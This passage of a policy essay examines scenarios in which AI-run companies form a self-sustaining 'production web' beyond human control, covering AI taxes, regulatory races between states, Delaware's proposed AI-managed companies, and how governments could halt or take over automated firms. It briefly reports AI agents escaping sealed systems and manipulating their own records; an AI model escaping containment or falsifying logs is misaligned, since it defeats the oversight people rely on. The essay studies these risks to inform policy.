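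A token tax would raise little money from a production web, where AI-run companies trade mostly with one another. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final customers and exempt sales between businesses, so as not to discourage investment. A steel company and a robot company that traded only with each other would therefore pay nothing. Irwin and colleagues also consider a tax on computing power, which could reach both companies but would raise less as software became more efficient.

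The token tax would also replace the government's revenue without making the government need its citizens. Irwin and colleagues warn that governments living on AI taxes such as this one could behave like rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than mainly on taxes from their citizens. If the government gives an unemployed household $100, the household spends it all on AI services, and $9 comes back in token tax, the household still costs the government $91. Kulveit and colleagues similarly object that redistribution in general protects people from companies by making them dependent on the state, which gains economic leverage over them.

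### Owning a share of AI

Under public ownership, the state or its citizens would hold part of the AI companies or of the machines. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) calls its version "social automation funds". Research on oil gives a reason for caution about state ownership, because oil-rich autocracies became harder to remove after governments, rather than foreign companies, collected the profits. Ross also cites a study of five oil-rich former Soviet states, which found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Norway shows that a state fund can work, but the country had an honest government before it created the fund.

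Giving shares to individuals would avoid some of this. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $30,000 a year for each citizen. If the government collects it all and hands back $20,000, people receive what the government chooses to give. If the companies pay citizens directly and the government taxes a third of it, the amounts are the same, but the government has to collect its $10,000 from them. The Indonesian experiment suggests that people watch officials more closely when the money feels like their own.

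The argument for passing such laws early is that citizens can still bargain, because governments need their work and taxes now and may not later. Irwin and colleagues call it imperative to legislate before governments lose all incentive to do so, but they would delay the tax itself until AI profits become very large. In the meantime, a later government could repeal a tax that nobody had yet benefited from. A dividend that people already receive is harder to abolish, but it can still be cut. In 2016, Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the annual payment that residents receive from the state's oil fund, because the state was short of money.

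Shared ownership would also change how voters felt about a halt. A household living on $20,000 a year from AI companies would have more power over its government than one living on benefits, but it would lose that income if the government stopped the companies.

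## Competition between countries and the companies' choice of jurisdiction

A government might want to keep automated companies under human direction but not act, for fear that they would leave. The sixth premise of the production web stories is that countries with strict rules lose to countries with lax ones. Jurisdictional arbitrage means moving a company, or its legal home, to wherever the rules are loosest. If governments loosen their own rules to win the companies back, the result is a race to the bottom. In version 1c, this can happen without anyone being corrupt or foolish, because a country that loosens its rules does benefit for a while.

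*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* does not specify what the companies move when they change jurisdiction. A company can change its legal home with little more than paperwork and a shareholder vote. A steel mill takes years to rebuild elsewhere, and it needs ore, power and a port. Customers hardly move. A country that applies its rules only to companies registered there will quickly lose control over them, while one that applies its rules to everyone who sells there will keep control for as long as companies want its customers.

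### A choice between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to admit automated companies or to restrict them by requiring human review. If only one admits them, it gains 3 because it attracts the whole industry, and the other loses 1 in departing business. If both admit them, each gains 1. Each state's decision to admit them also does harm d to both states, for example by using up shared water or by weakening people's control over the economy.

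| A state's choice | The other restricts | The other admits |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | −1 − d |
| Admit | 3 − d | 1 − 2d |

If the other state restricts the companies, a state does better to admit them when 3 − d is greater than 0, which means d is below 3. If the other state admits them, a state does better to admit them too when 1 − 2d is greater than −1 − d, which means d is below 2. A state therefore does better to admit the companies whatever the other does if d is below 2, and to restrict them whatever the other does if d is above 3. But if d is above 0.5, both states end up worse off when both admit the companies than when neither does.

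| d | Admit alone | Restrict alone | Both admit | What the states do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 | Both admit, and both gain |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | Both admit, and both lose |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −4 | One admits, and the other stays out |
| 4 | −1 | −5 | −7 | Both restrict |

Version 1c describes the second row. The premise therefore fails if the harm is very small, because nobody regrets the outcome, or if the harm is large and leaders know it.

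Leaders act on the harm they expect. If d is really 4 and both governments believe it is 1, both admit the companies and each loses 7. Small differences in leaders' estimates can change their decisions. A leader who sees a 5% chance that d is 20, and otherwise expects 0.2, expects d to average about 1.2 and will admit the companies. A leader who puts that chance at 10% expects an average of about 2.2 and will not follow a rival that has admitted them.

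The harm may also grow. If d is 0.2 at first, both states admit the companies for good reasons. Suppose d later rises to 4, and a state loses 3 by expelling companies that people have come to rely on. A state that expels them alone gains 2, moving from −7 to −5, but loses 3, so it keeps them. If both expelled them, each would move from −7 to 0, a net gain of 4 after the loss of 3. They would have to act together, which they didn't need to do at the start.

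The model is pessimistic in assuming that states choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every year, that d is 1, and that both have agreed to restrict the companies and can see each year what the other is doing. A state that breaks the agreement gains 2 in the first year. If the other state then admits the companies too, both lose 1 in every later year, and by the fourth year the state that broke the agreement is worse off overall than if it had kept it. That would deter a patient government, but perhaps not a president with three years left in office.

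### Delaware's companies without people

The closest real case is in Delaware, the US state where most large American companies are legally based. In July 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) announced a plan for the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay runs Norm AI, which turns laws and regulations into rules for AI systems. Their article in Fortune (2026) argues that a legal form would make an AI's conduct traceable and give victims a defined target for their claims. Nay argued in 2023 that some states' existing laws already seem to leave room for a company run by an AI agent. If he is right, an automated company doesn't need Delaware's new form, and blocking the plan would not prevent a production web.

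The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, would create a trial program, or "regulatory sandbox", for AICs. Each AIC would have one owner, either a person or a Delaware company, and could pursue any lawful business except banking. A committee of officials, lawyers and AI specialists would choose the participants. The program would run for 30 months, and each test could last up to 24. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

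The owner would normally owe nothing for the AIC's debts, or for harm it did, if the AIC had enough capital at the time. This means that its assets exceeded its debts by at least a minimum set by the secretary of state, and that it held at least that minimum in cash. The owner would still be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or willfully break the law, or for knowingly letting it work outside its stated purpose. If the minimum were $1 million, and an AIC with $2 million in cash and no debts did $50 million of damage, its victims could collect the $2 million. They might get more, because the draft obliges the owner to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. But the draft also says that owners don't have to pay an AIC's debts merely because they own it, so a court might have to decide which clause prevails.

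In some ways the trial would make a halt easier than ordinary company law does. Every applicant would have to swear that it can shut down its AI agent. The secretary of state could order an AIC to dissolve at once if there were reasonable grounds to believe it was breaking the law, exceeding its purpose or harming the interests of Delaware or its residents. The draft also allows agreements with other states and foreign regulators that would let AICs operate there and let companies authorized there into Delaware's trial. But harm to people elsewhere would not be grounds for dissolution unless it also broke a law or offended public policy, so in the model's terms Delaware would count only its own share of d.

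The draft would hinder another kind of halt, in which people take over the management and keep the business going. An owner could run an AIC without an AI manager for 30 days. After that, the owner would have to appoint a new one, and a court could dissolve the AIC for lacking one. To keep human managers, the owner would have to move the business into an ordinary company.

AICs in the trial could deal only with companies and other organizations, so consumers would be fairly safe. But a production web consists of trade between companies, and the draft's definition of a trading partner does not exclude other AICs.

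### Who will go first

Delaware has a strong reason to act quickly. The more than two million companies registered there bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Fasken. Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away with laws that favor managers. Each AI corporation would pay Delaware $1,000 a year, so 100,000 of them would add about 5% to what companies already pay. Fasken reports that the secretary of state has indicated that such income is part of the reason for the proposal.

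Supporters also argue that AI-run companies will appear somewhere regardless. Asked about slowing down, Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, said, "It is coming, and the solution is not ignoring it", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the idea. The investor Mark Cuban said that the "first to market makes a killing", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

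Cuban's argument is about the payoff of 3 that a state gets if it alone admits the companies. Meyer's is about what to do if others admit them anyway, and in the model that favors admitting them only while d is below 2. Fasken describes another argument from supporters, that inaction would push AI commerce offshore, beyond the reach of American regulators. If AICs came to Delaware instead, the state's supervision would reduce the harm itself. But a company that wanted to escape supervision would be unlikely to apply for a trial in which officials can read its records and dissolve it. The applicants would more likely be companies that would otherwise have kept human managers.

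Argentina also has a bill for AI-run companies, so the claim that other countries are moving has some basis. The bill keeps a human administrator, but whether that makes it stricter than Delaware's draft depends on what the administrator can do. An administrator who could review and reverse the software's important decisions would put the company under human oversight. One who only signed documents would give a court a person to summon, which Delaware's draft already does by requiring a human contact for each AIC. If companies prefer to have no administrator, Argentina would face pressure to drop the requirement once Delaware's law was in force, and that would be a small, clear test of the premise.

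Opposition in Delaware grew as AI agents caused trouble. When the legislature backed the idea of a trial, State Senator Stephanie Hansen said the trial would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News, the state's official news service. By September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, she told WHYY that the incidents gave her "a lot of pause". Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, replied that the agents had escaped from sealed computer systems, whereas Delaware was proposing a legal framework. He compared the sealed systems to a firewall and the legal framework to a fire code. His reply is fair but incomplete. Fasken points out that some of the agents had manipulated records, and Delaware's supervision would rely on an AIC's log of its own actions.

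On October 26, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House oversight committee, wrote to Meyer. Comer was concerned that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, with hidden interests using Delaware's rules to lock out competitors. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reported that he asked for documents going back to January 2025, including AI chat logs, by November 9. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reported that Meyer dismissed the timing, five days before an election, and that the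 state had paid Nay's company $10,000 for consulting in September.

Comer will not lead the committee for much longer, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), but the objection may outlast his chairmanship. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, told Delaware Public Media that the liability shield would encourage riskier models and that concerns about AI are not partisan. He thought only a federal takeover of corporate law could end Delaware's company registration business.

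By late October, Delaware's AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Lawmakers expect to consider it after they return in January 2027, and it needs three-fifths of the votes in each house because it includes a tax. So in its first test, competition between jurisdictions has produced a proposal for a cautious, temporary trial, which officials delayed while they argued about it. But Congress can overrule a state that goes too far, and countries have no such authority above them.

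### Charters, taxes and ships

Delaware owes its position to earlier competition between states. In the 1890s New Jersey had the most permissive company law in the United States and attracted the largest companies. In 1913 its governor, Woodrow Wilson, signed seven strict antitrust laws, and companies began moving to Delaware. New Jersey repealed the laws within a few years but never recovered its lead. This episode matches version 1c almost exactly, except that the companies moved only their legal homes and New Jersey kept its factories.

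Legal scholars still disagree about how harmful that race was. William Cary argued in 1974 that it had weakened protection for shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in a company whose state lets managers cheat them, so states have a reason to write good laws. If Winter is right, competition protects investors because they can refuse to buy, but it does not protect people who live near a factory and never bought anything from its owners.

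Competition over tax has been harder to stop. The average corporate tax rate around the world fell from about 40% in 1980 to less than 24% in the early 2020s, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies shifted more than a third of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. The companies shifted these profits mostly on paper and moved far fewer machines and workers. If that pattern held for automated companies, lax countries would collect registrations and fees while the plants stayed where strict governments could regulate them.

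In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it only 5, another country where it operates may collect the other 10. The haven then gains little from its low rate and might as well collect the 15 itself, which is why Bermuda introduced a 15% tax in 2025. Governments can therefore end a race to attract companies without every haven's consent, because the countries where companies do business can remove the benefit of moving to a haven.

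The global minimum tax also shows how a powerful country can weaken an international agreement. President Trump withdrew American support in January 2025, and Congress considered extra taxes on countries that applied the rules to American companies. The G7 countries agreed that June to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the system, and the wider group accepted the exemption in January 2026. The minimum tax still applies to companies from elsewhere. The United States could weaken an agreement on automated companies in the same way, because most leading AI developers are American.

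Shipping has the longest record of companies choosing their jurisdiction. Owners register ships under "flags of convenience", in countries with low fees and light rules. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which own few ships themselves, have more than two-fifths of the world's cargo capacity on their registers. The supertanker *Amoco Cadiz*, which flew the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany in 1978 and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain dangerous ones. They share the results and check ships with poor records more often. Flags of convenience are still common, but a ship's safety no longer depends only on the country that registered it.

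Ports can inspect ships because ships have to visit them. Automated companies would similarly have to accept inspection while they needed to sell to people or buy from human-overseen companies, but not once the production web could supply itself.

### Strict rules that spread

Strict rules in one place sometimes spread to others. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, the United States required new tankers visiting its ports to have double hulls. Owners wanted to sell oil to Americans, and in 1992 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a similar rule for the world. The political scientist David Vogel called this pattern the "California effect", after the state whose strict limits on car exhaust spread to other states. The law professor Anu Bradford named its European counterpart the "Brussels effect".

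Bradford argues that a large market can export its rules only if it has capable regulators, companies cannot escape the rules by moving, and making one version for everybody costs less than making several. Rules about products spread more easily than rules about capital because consumers stay where they are. A rule that a person must review a company's decisions applies to how the company works, and the product can be the same with or without the review. An automated steelmaker could therefore keep human reviewers for its European sales and let software handle the rest.

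Governments can still charge for how a product was made. Since January 2026 the European Union has imposed a carbon charge on imported steel, cement and some other goods, based on the emissions from producing them. A charge on goods from companies without human review could work similarly if inspectors could check the review abroad. Suppose that in the two-state model such a charge cuts the gain to a state that alone admits the companies from 3 to 0.5, and the business lost by a state that alone restricts them from 1 to 0.2. If d is 1, a state that expects the other to restrict now does better to restrict as well, because admitting would bring −0.5. A state that expects the other to admit would still admit them too, because that brings −1 and restricting brings −1.2. Both states could therefore keep restricting, but only if each trusted the other to do so.

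Critch acknowledged in his 2021 post that races to the top and to the middle also have historical precedent, and that competition works differently in different industries. He cited a 2020 paper by Will Hunt on aviation. Airlines have good reason to be careful because a crash frightens away their own passengers, while a company whose harm falls on strangers decades later has much less reason to be.

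In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in its AI Act, a law that was supposed to show the Brussels effect at work, the National Law Review reported. Systems used in areas such as hiring and credit now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028, a year later than planned. The arguments for the delay included worries about falling behind the United States and China, and the lateness of technical standards that companies needed in order to know how to comply. The delay is modest evidence for the premise, since the EU put off its strictest rules partly under competitive pressure but kept them, and the same package added a ban on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent.

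### Great powers and slow changes

If two large powers agreed, they could do more than any market rule to halt an economy of AI-run companies. In the 2021 discussion, Carl Shulman pointed out that few governments would need to agree. The United States had an economy of over $20 trillion, or more than $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan, while China's was over $14 trillion and the world's over $130 trillion. Power was even more concentrated in AI and computing. These governments regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They could accept a large loss of output and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman thought the prospect of imminent death would make them treat the problem like nuclear weapons, which they have avoided using on each other, rather than like climate change. He added that this could change if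 AI let tiny companies and countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

In the model, Shulman's leaders know that d is far above 3 because their AI advisers have told them. Critch replied, in his story of two cultures, that the shift toward full automation would be too subtle to prompt them to meet. This is plausible because small differences in growth add up without any single year looking like an emergency. If two countries' economies start at the same size and one grows one percentage point faster each year, it will be about 10% larger after ten years and 35% larger after thirty.

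Paul Christiano doubted that low-tax countries would win so easily. He thought their advantage would build up very slowly, and that wars had historically taken away wealth much faster. If so, governments would have decades to respond, though the extra time would help only if someone warned of the problem.

The great powers Shulman describes could probably force a small haven to close. Delaware would seem harder to close, because it belongs to the leading power and is the legal home of most of that country's largest companies. Washington might do it for domestic reasons, as Comer's letter suggests, but another country could not do it without shutting American companies out of its market.

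The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This counts against the strongest form of Critch's reply, because leaders did meet while there was time to act. But they met after a summer in which AI agents had broken into company and government systems. An incident channel suits events like these, but a steady rise in the share of trade between automated companies would produce no incident to report.

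## Dependence on what the companies produce

According to the seventh premise of the production web stories, people come to live on what the automated companies make, so even if Washington and Beijing agreed to halt their companies, they could not keep people fed and warm the next day.

People can depend on the companies for goods, for income, or for skills they no longer have. Depending on them for goods such as food, electricity and medicine is the most dangerous, because people cannot buy these goods at any price if nobody is making them.

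People can depend on the companies for income when profits fund their pensions, public services or savings. If the plants keep working, a government can replace lost payments by taxing or borrowing, so lost income is easier to repair than lost goods. But the financial damage comes earlier, because share prices fall as soon as investors expect a halt. A pension fund with 40% of its money in automated companies would lose a fifth of its value if their shares halved, perhaps months before the halt began.

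The other losses last longer when people have also lost the skills to do the work themselves. Disruption may last a week in a country whose engineers can still run a water plant by hand, but a decade if the country has to train them first.

### Ants, power grids and sensible steps

Critch and Russell's comparison with the ants that guard acacia trees simplifies the biology a little. The ants live on nectar that contains no sucrose (ordinary sugar). Their larvae can digest sucrose but the adults cannot, according to a National Geographic (2013) report on the work of the ecologist Martin Heil. Heil found that a protein in the nectar permanently disables the necessary enzyme when a newly emerged adult first drinks it. His study, *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism* (2014), concludes that the tree manipulates the ant into greater dependence.

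So each ant can eat other food at first and loses that ability after one meal, not through long disuse. The nearest human equivalent is a trainee who uses AI from the first day and never learns the skill an older colleague still has. Schools and employers could prevent that by first teaching people to do the work without AI. The comparison also understates the risk to people, because the tree needs the ants that guard it, while a complete production web no longer needs people.

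*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a slower process called "irreversible entanglement". Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up. Essential infrastructure comes to rely on automated processes, people lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would do more and more damage. People give up control through small decisions that each save some time or money.

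Some evidence suggests that people lose skills quickly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

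People may also stop learning skills before machines can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a task looks likely to be automated soon, companies have less reason to train people for it, and people have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people then becomes another reason to automate.

A hypothetical example shows why sensible steps can be so costly in total. Ten electricity utilities run their networks with software, and each spends $2 million a year on a crew that could run its network by hand. Each utility's software has a 5% chance of failing in any year. A failure costs nothing if the utility has its own crew, $10 million if it has to borrow a neighbor's, and $200 million if there is no crew to borrow.

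When a neighboring utility has a crew that can run a network without the software, a utility's own crew prevents only $500,000 in losses a year on average. That is less than the crew costs, so the utility sensibly dismisses it. Nine of ten utilities do this and together save $18 million a year. The tenth keeps its crew because it would otherwise lose an average of $10 million a year. Then the government halts the software at all ten. The remaining crew can run only one network, and the other nine utilities lose $1.8 billion in total. Each utility judged its own risks correctly, but none had a reason to prepare for all ten stopping at once.

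### How long a country could last

Whether a country could survive switching off its automated companies depends mainly on how much it has stockpiled and how quickly people could rebuild supply without them.

Suppose people can still produce a share h of the food and fuel the country normally uses after the switch-off. Production then rises steadily and is back to normal after R months. In the meantime, the government rations everyone to a share r of normal use. The shortfall starts at r − h and disappears after R(r − h)/(1 − h) months. Its average is half its starting size, so the country needs a stock equal to R(r − h)²/(2(1 − h)) months of normal use.

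The table gives the longest rebuilding time that a country could survive with a given stock.

| Stock of food and fuel | No rationing, no human-run supply | Rationing to 70%, no human-run supply | Rationing to 70%, people still run 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 49 months | 77 months |

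Real stocks are closest to the middle row. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's cereal stocks at about 30% of a year's use, or between three and four months, and China holds a large part of them. Most members of the International Energy Agency have to keep oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. With stocks like these, a country that rationed strictly would get through if it could rebuild human-run supply in a year, but not if it needed five.

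The harm from a shutdown grows faster and faster as people hand over more of the work, especially if rebuilding takes longer because skilled people have retired. The ration stays at 70% in the next table.

| Share of supply that people can still run | Rebuilding time | Stock needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 months | About 2 days |
| 40% | 12 months | About 4 weeks |
| 20% | 24 months | Nearly 4 months |
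| None | 48 months | Nearly 12 months |

The first steps do almost no harm, so it is easy to believe that the later ones will be equally harmless. The second table also suggests that a country could prepare for a halt more effectively by keeping some human-run farms and power stations than by stockpiling goods. If rebuilding takes 24 months, having people run 40% of the supply instead of none cuts the necessary stock from almost six months' worth to less than two.

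The example is too hopeful because it treats food and fuel as one good. Grain keeps for years, but batteries can supply electricity for only hours, and a city without treated water is in danger within days. People's survival depends on whichever necessity is scarcest. Damage to equipment could also make rebuilding take longer, no matter how many engineers the country had. Hendrycks and colleagues note that large electrical transformers can take years to replace, and describe how hackers could burn them out by making thermostats switch on and off every few minutes.

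Critch and Russell's best case is decades of dislocation after an orderly shutdown, which implies a much longer rebuilding time than any in the tables. Rebuilding could plausibly take that long if nobody under sixty had ever run a power station, but that is hard to believe if people had given up the work only ten years earlier.

### Taking over without switching off

Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI with dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But people still control power grids. Operators change the output of power stations from minute to minute, regulators set prices, and governments have taken whole grids into public ownership without interrupting the supply. A system that people cannot safely switch off is out of their control only if they also cannot steer it. Halting an economy of AI-run companies also need not mean stopping the machines.

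Governments already take over companies that the public cannot do without and keep their services running. When an American bank fails, the authority that licensed it closes it and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC takes over the bank's accounts, buildings and systems. It usually sells them to another bank over a weekend, or runs the bank itself for a while. Shareholders generally lose everything, but customers can keep using their accounts. After regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, depositors could reach all their money the following Monday. The FDIC offered most of the staff 45 more days of work at one and a half times their pay.

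Utilities have similar arrangements. When Bulb, a British energy supplier with more than 1.5 million customers, failed in November 2021, a court appointed administrators whose first duty was to keep supplying those customers rather than to repay its lenders. The government lent the money for this, nobody lost their supply, and a competitor took over the customers a year later.

These companies had run out of money, and their owners had little reason to resist. British Steel is a closer parallel because its owner and the government wanted different things. In April 2025 the Chinese company Jingye was preparing to shut the last two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which would have been very hard to restart once cold. Parliament met on a Saturday and that day passed a law letting ministers direct the plant. Jingye still owned it, but officials arranged deliveries of coal and iron ore, and the furnaces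 kept burning.

This worked because thousands of steelworkers knew how to run the furnaces and were willing to do it for the government. An administrator of an automated company would need a few people who understood the plant well enough to recognize a dangerous order, and software that followed the administrator's instructions instead of the former board's. Whether the software would do so is again the problem of obedient AI. If it did, a government could take over a steel mill by giving the software new instructions, and neither the stock of food nor the rebuilding time would matter. Otherwise, the government would have to switch the software off and face all the consequences listed in the tables.

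On its own, the seventh premise therefore makes a sudden shutdown terrible but doesn't prevent a takeover. Preventing one also requires either the second premise, that the companies' AI doesn't serve people faithfully, or the eighth, that the companies can defend their plants.

Scale is a more practical obstacle. In 2010, the worst year after the financial crisis, 157 American banks failed, most of them small. If a country had 5,000 large automated companies and needed 20 knowledgeable people for each, it would have to find 100,000 people at once. It could start with the companies that supply food, power and water, and it could plan ahead. Since the 2008 crisis the largest American banks have had to file "living wills", plans for closing them in an orderly way. A similar plan for an automated company could list who can give its software orders and how to run its plants by hand at a reduced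 rate. Regulators would have to rehearse the plans. Switzerland had spent years planning how to wind up Credit Suisse, but when the bank was failing in March 2023, the government judged the plan too risky and arranged a sale to its rival UBS.

### Three emergencies

In the spring of 2020 governments stopped a large part of their economies within weeks to slow the spread of Covid-19. British output fell by about a quarter between February and April. Governments kept essential work going by listing who could still go to work. The Office for National Statistics counted about a third of British workers in key occupations and industries. Governments also replaced lost incomes. Britain paid 80% of the wages of employees whose work had stopped, up to £2,500 a month. In the United States, government payments more than made up for lost wages, so household income rose even though output fell by about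 9% from its peak.

This is good evidence that dependence on income doesn't make even a very expensive stop impossible. It is weaker evidence about dependence on goods, because governments mostly stopped things that people could do without for some months, such as restaurant meals and flights. Closures that affected food did not last. Outbreaks among workers closed several large American meat plants that April, and pork processing fell by about 40% at the worst point. President Trump signed an order to keep the plants open, though workers were still falling ill.

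The lists of essential work suggest that a government could halt only part of the economy, an option missing from the production web stories. In the thirty-year example of an economy that grows tenfold, households end up consuming 100 of the 1,000 units of output. If replacing the equipment behind those 100 units takes another 20, a government could stop almost nine tenths of the economy without reducing what households consume. This becomes easier toward the end of the stories, as less and less of what the companies do benefits people and the rest uses up the water and the air. Officials would still have to work out which mines and mills the 120 units relied on, without the human managers they could ask in 2020. Share prices would also collapse, so households that lived on dividends would need payments like those of 2020.

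The bank rescues of 2008 show how dependence on income can change a government's mind. On September 29, two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the US House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue fund for the financial system. American share prices fell by almost 9% that day, and the House approved a revised version that Friday. Many of the banks' managers kept their jobs and many shareholders kept their stakes, because governments feared what a failure would do to everybody else. Automated companies that the country's pensions depended on would have the same protection without lobbying for it.

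Governments did not rescue every bank, though. In the week before the vote, regulators had closed Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, and sold it overnight to JPMorgan Chase. Its branches opened as usual the next morning. Britain took over most of the Royal Bank of Scotland and owned part of it until May 2025. The public depended on these banks as much as on any others, and the authorities still removed the owners or took control, because a buyer or a treasury was ready to keep the business going.

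The third emergency began on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of the world's total. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and Delta Air Lines needed about five days to recover. Some airports handed out handwritten boarding passes, and doctors went back to paper notes. Staff could do this because they remembered the manual methods or could work them out in a morning.

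The safety researcher David Woods uses the term "wide swath" outage for a breakdown that takes away critical services from many organizations that seem unrelated. His slides from a seminar in Norway, Woods (2025), list the failure at Amazon's cloud business on October 20, 2025, and others at Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare within about a month. Switching off AI models that many companies share would deliberately cause such an outage, with no corrected version to install afterwards. The companies' managers would probably not know beforehand which of their suppliers relied on those models.

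### How much companies depend on AI now

Surveys from 2026 disagree widely about how many companies use AI, mainly because they ask different people different questions. The US Census Bureau's survey has the most representative sample, with about 200,000 businesses asked every two weeks. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the survey that ended on November 1, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share was about 41% in early October, according to Willison's (2026) calculation from the bureau's data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The latest figures may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones, because the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" since October 19, after a presidential order changed the government's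 word for AI.

Other surveys find far more users. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September, a figure that almost certainly covers a different set of businesses from the Census Bureau's quarter. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 people surveyed around the world by the consulting firm McKinsey said their organizations regularly used AI somewhere. Among organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier.

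A halt depends more on whether companies could do without AI, and most still could. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau study, found that 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it, so the people who know the work are mostly still there. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their companies in the past three years.

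The production of goods depends least on AI agents. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents to the McKinsey survey used agents on a large scale in IT but only 3% did in manufacturing, the lowest share of any function. If a country switched off every AI agent in November 2026, it would have trouble with its software and customer service, but its farms and power stations would mostly keep running.

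The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that 75% of small businesses using AI thought limits on access would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. The Chamber opposes strict rules, so it had a motive for asking, but the answer is plausible. Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had been through its training program and found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reported. Many owners therefore already seem to expect limits on AI to hurt their profits, even though they could still work without it.

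People may be starting to lose software skills. Almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. A company that buys software can contact the people who wrote it, but if an agent wrote the software and no employee has studied it, the company needs an agent to repair it.

Dependence on income has gone furthest, although few companies yet earn much from using AI. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Anyone with a pension in an ordinary index fund would lose money as soon as a halt became likely. Because share prices depend on the profits investors expect in later years, a halt would already cause large financial losses, even though it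 would still cause little physical disruption.

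## Energy, chips and property law as means of stopping the companies

A government that accepted such losses and ordered a halt would still have to enforce it. The eighth premise is that it could not, because the companies' plants are too widespread and too well defended. In version 1c of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, officials find no way to shut the companies down without a civil war. But officials don't have to take a plant by force if they control something the company needs. Today that includes electricity, computer chips, and a legal system that recognizes the company's property.

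### Switching off a running data center

Texas Senate Bill 6 already lets the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), remotely disconnect large data centers when the grid is under extreme stress, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June 2025. The rule covers customers that use at least 75 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power plant, but exempts sites where an outage would endanger life.

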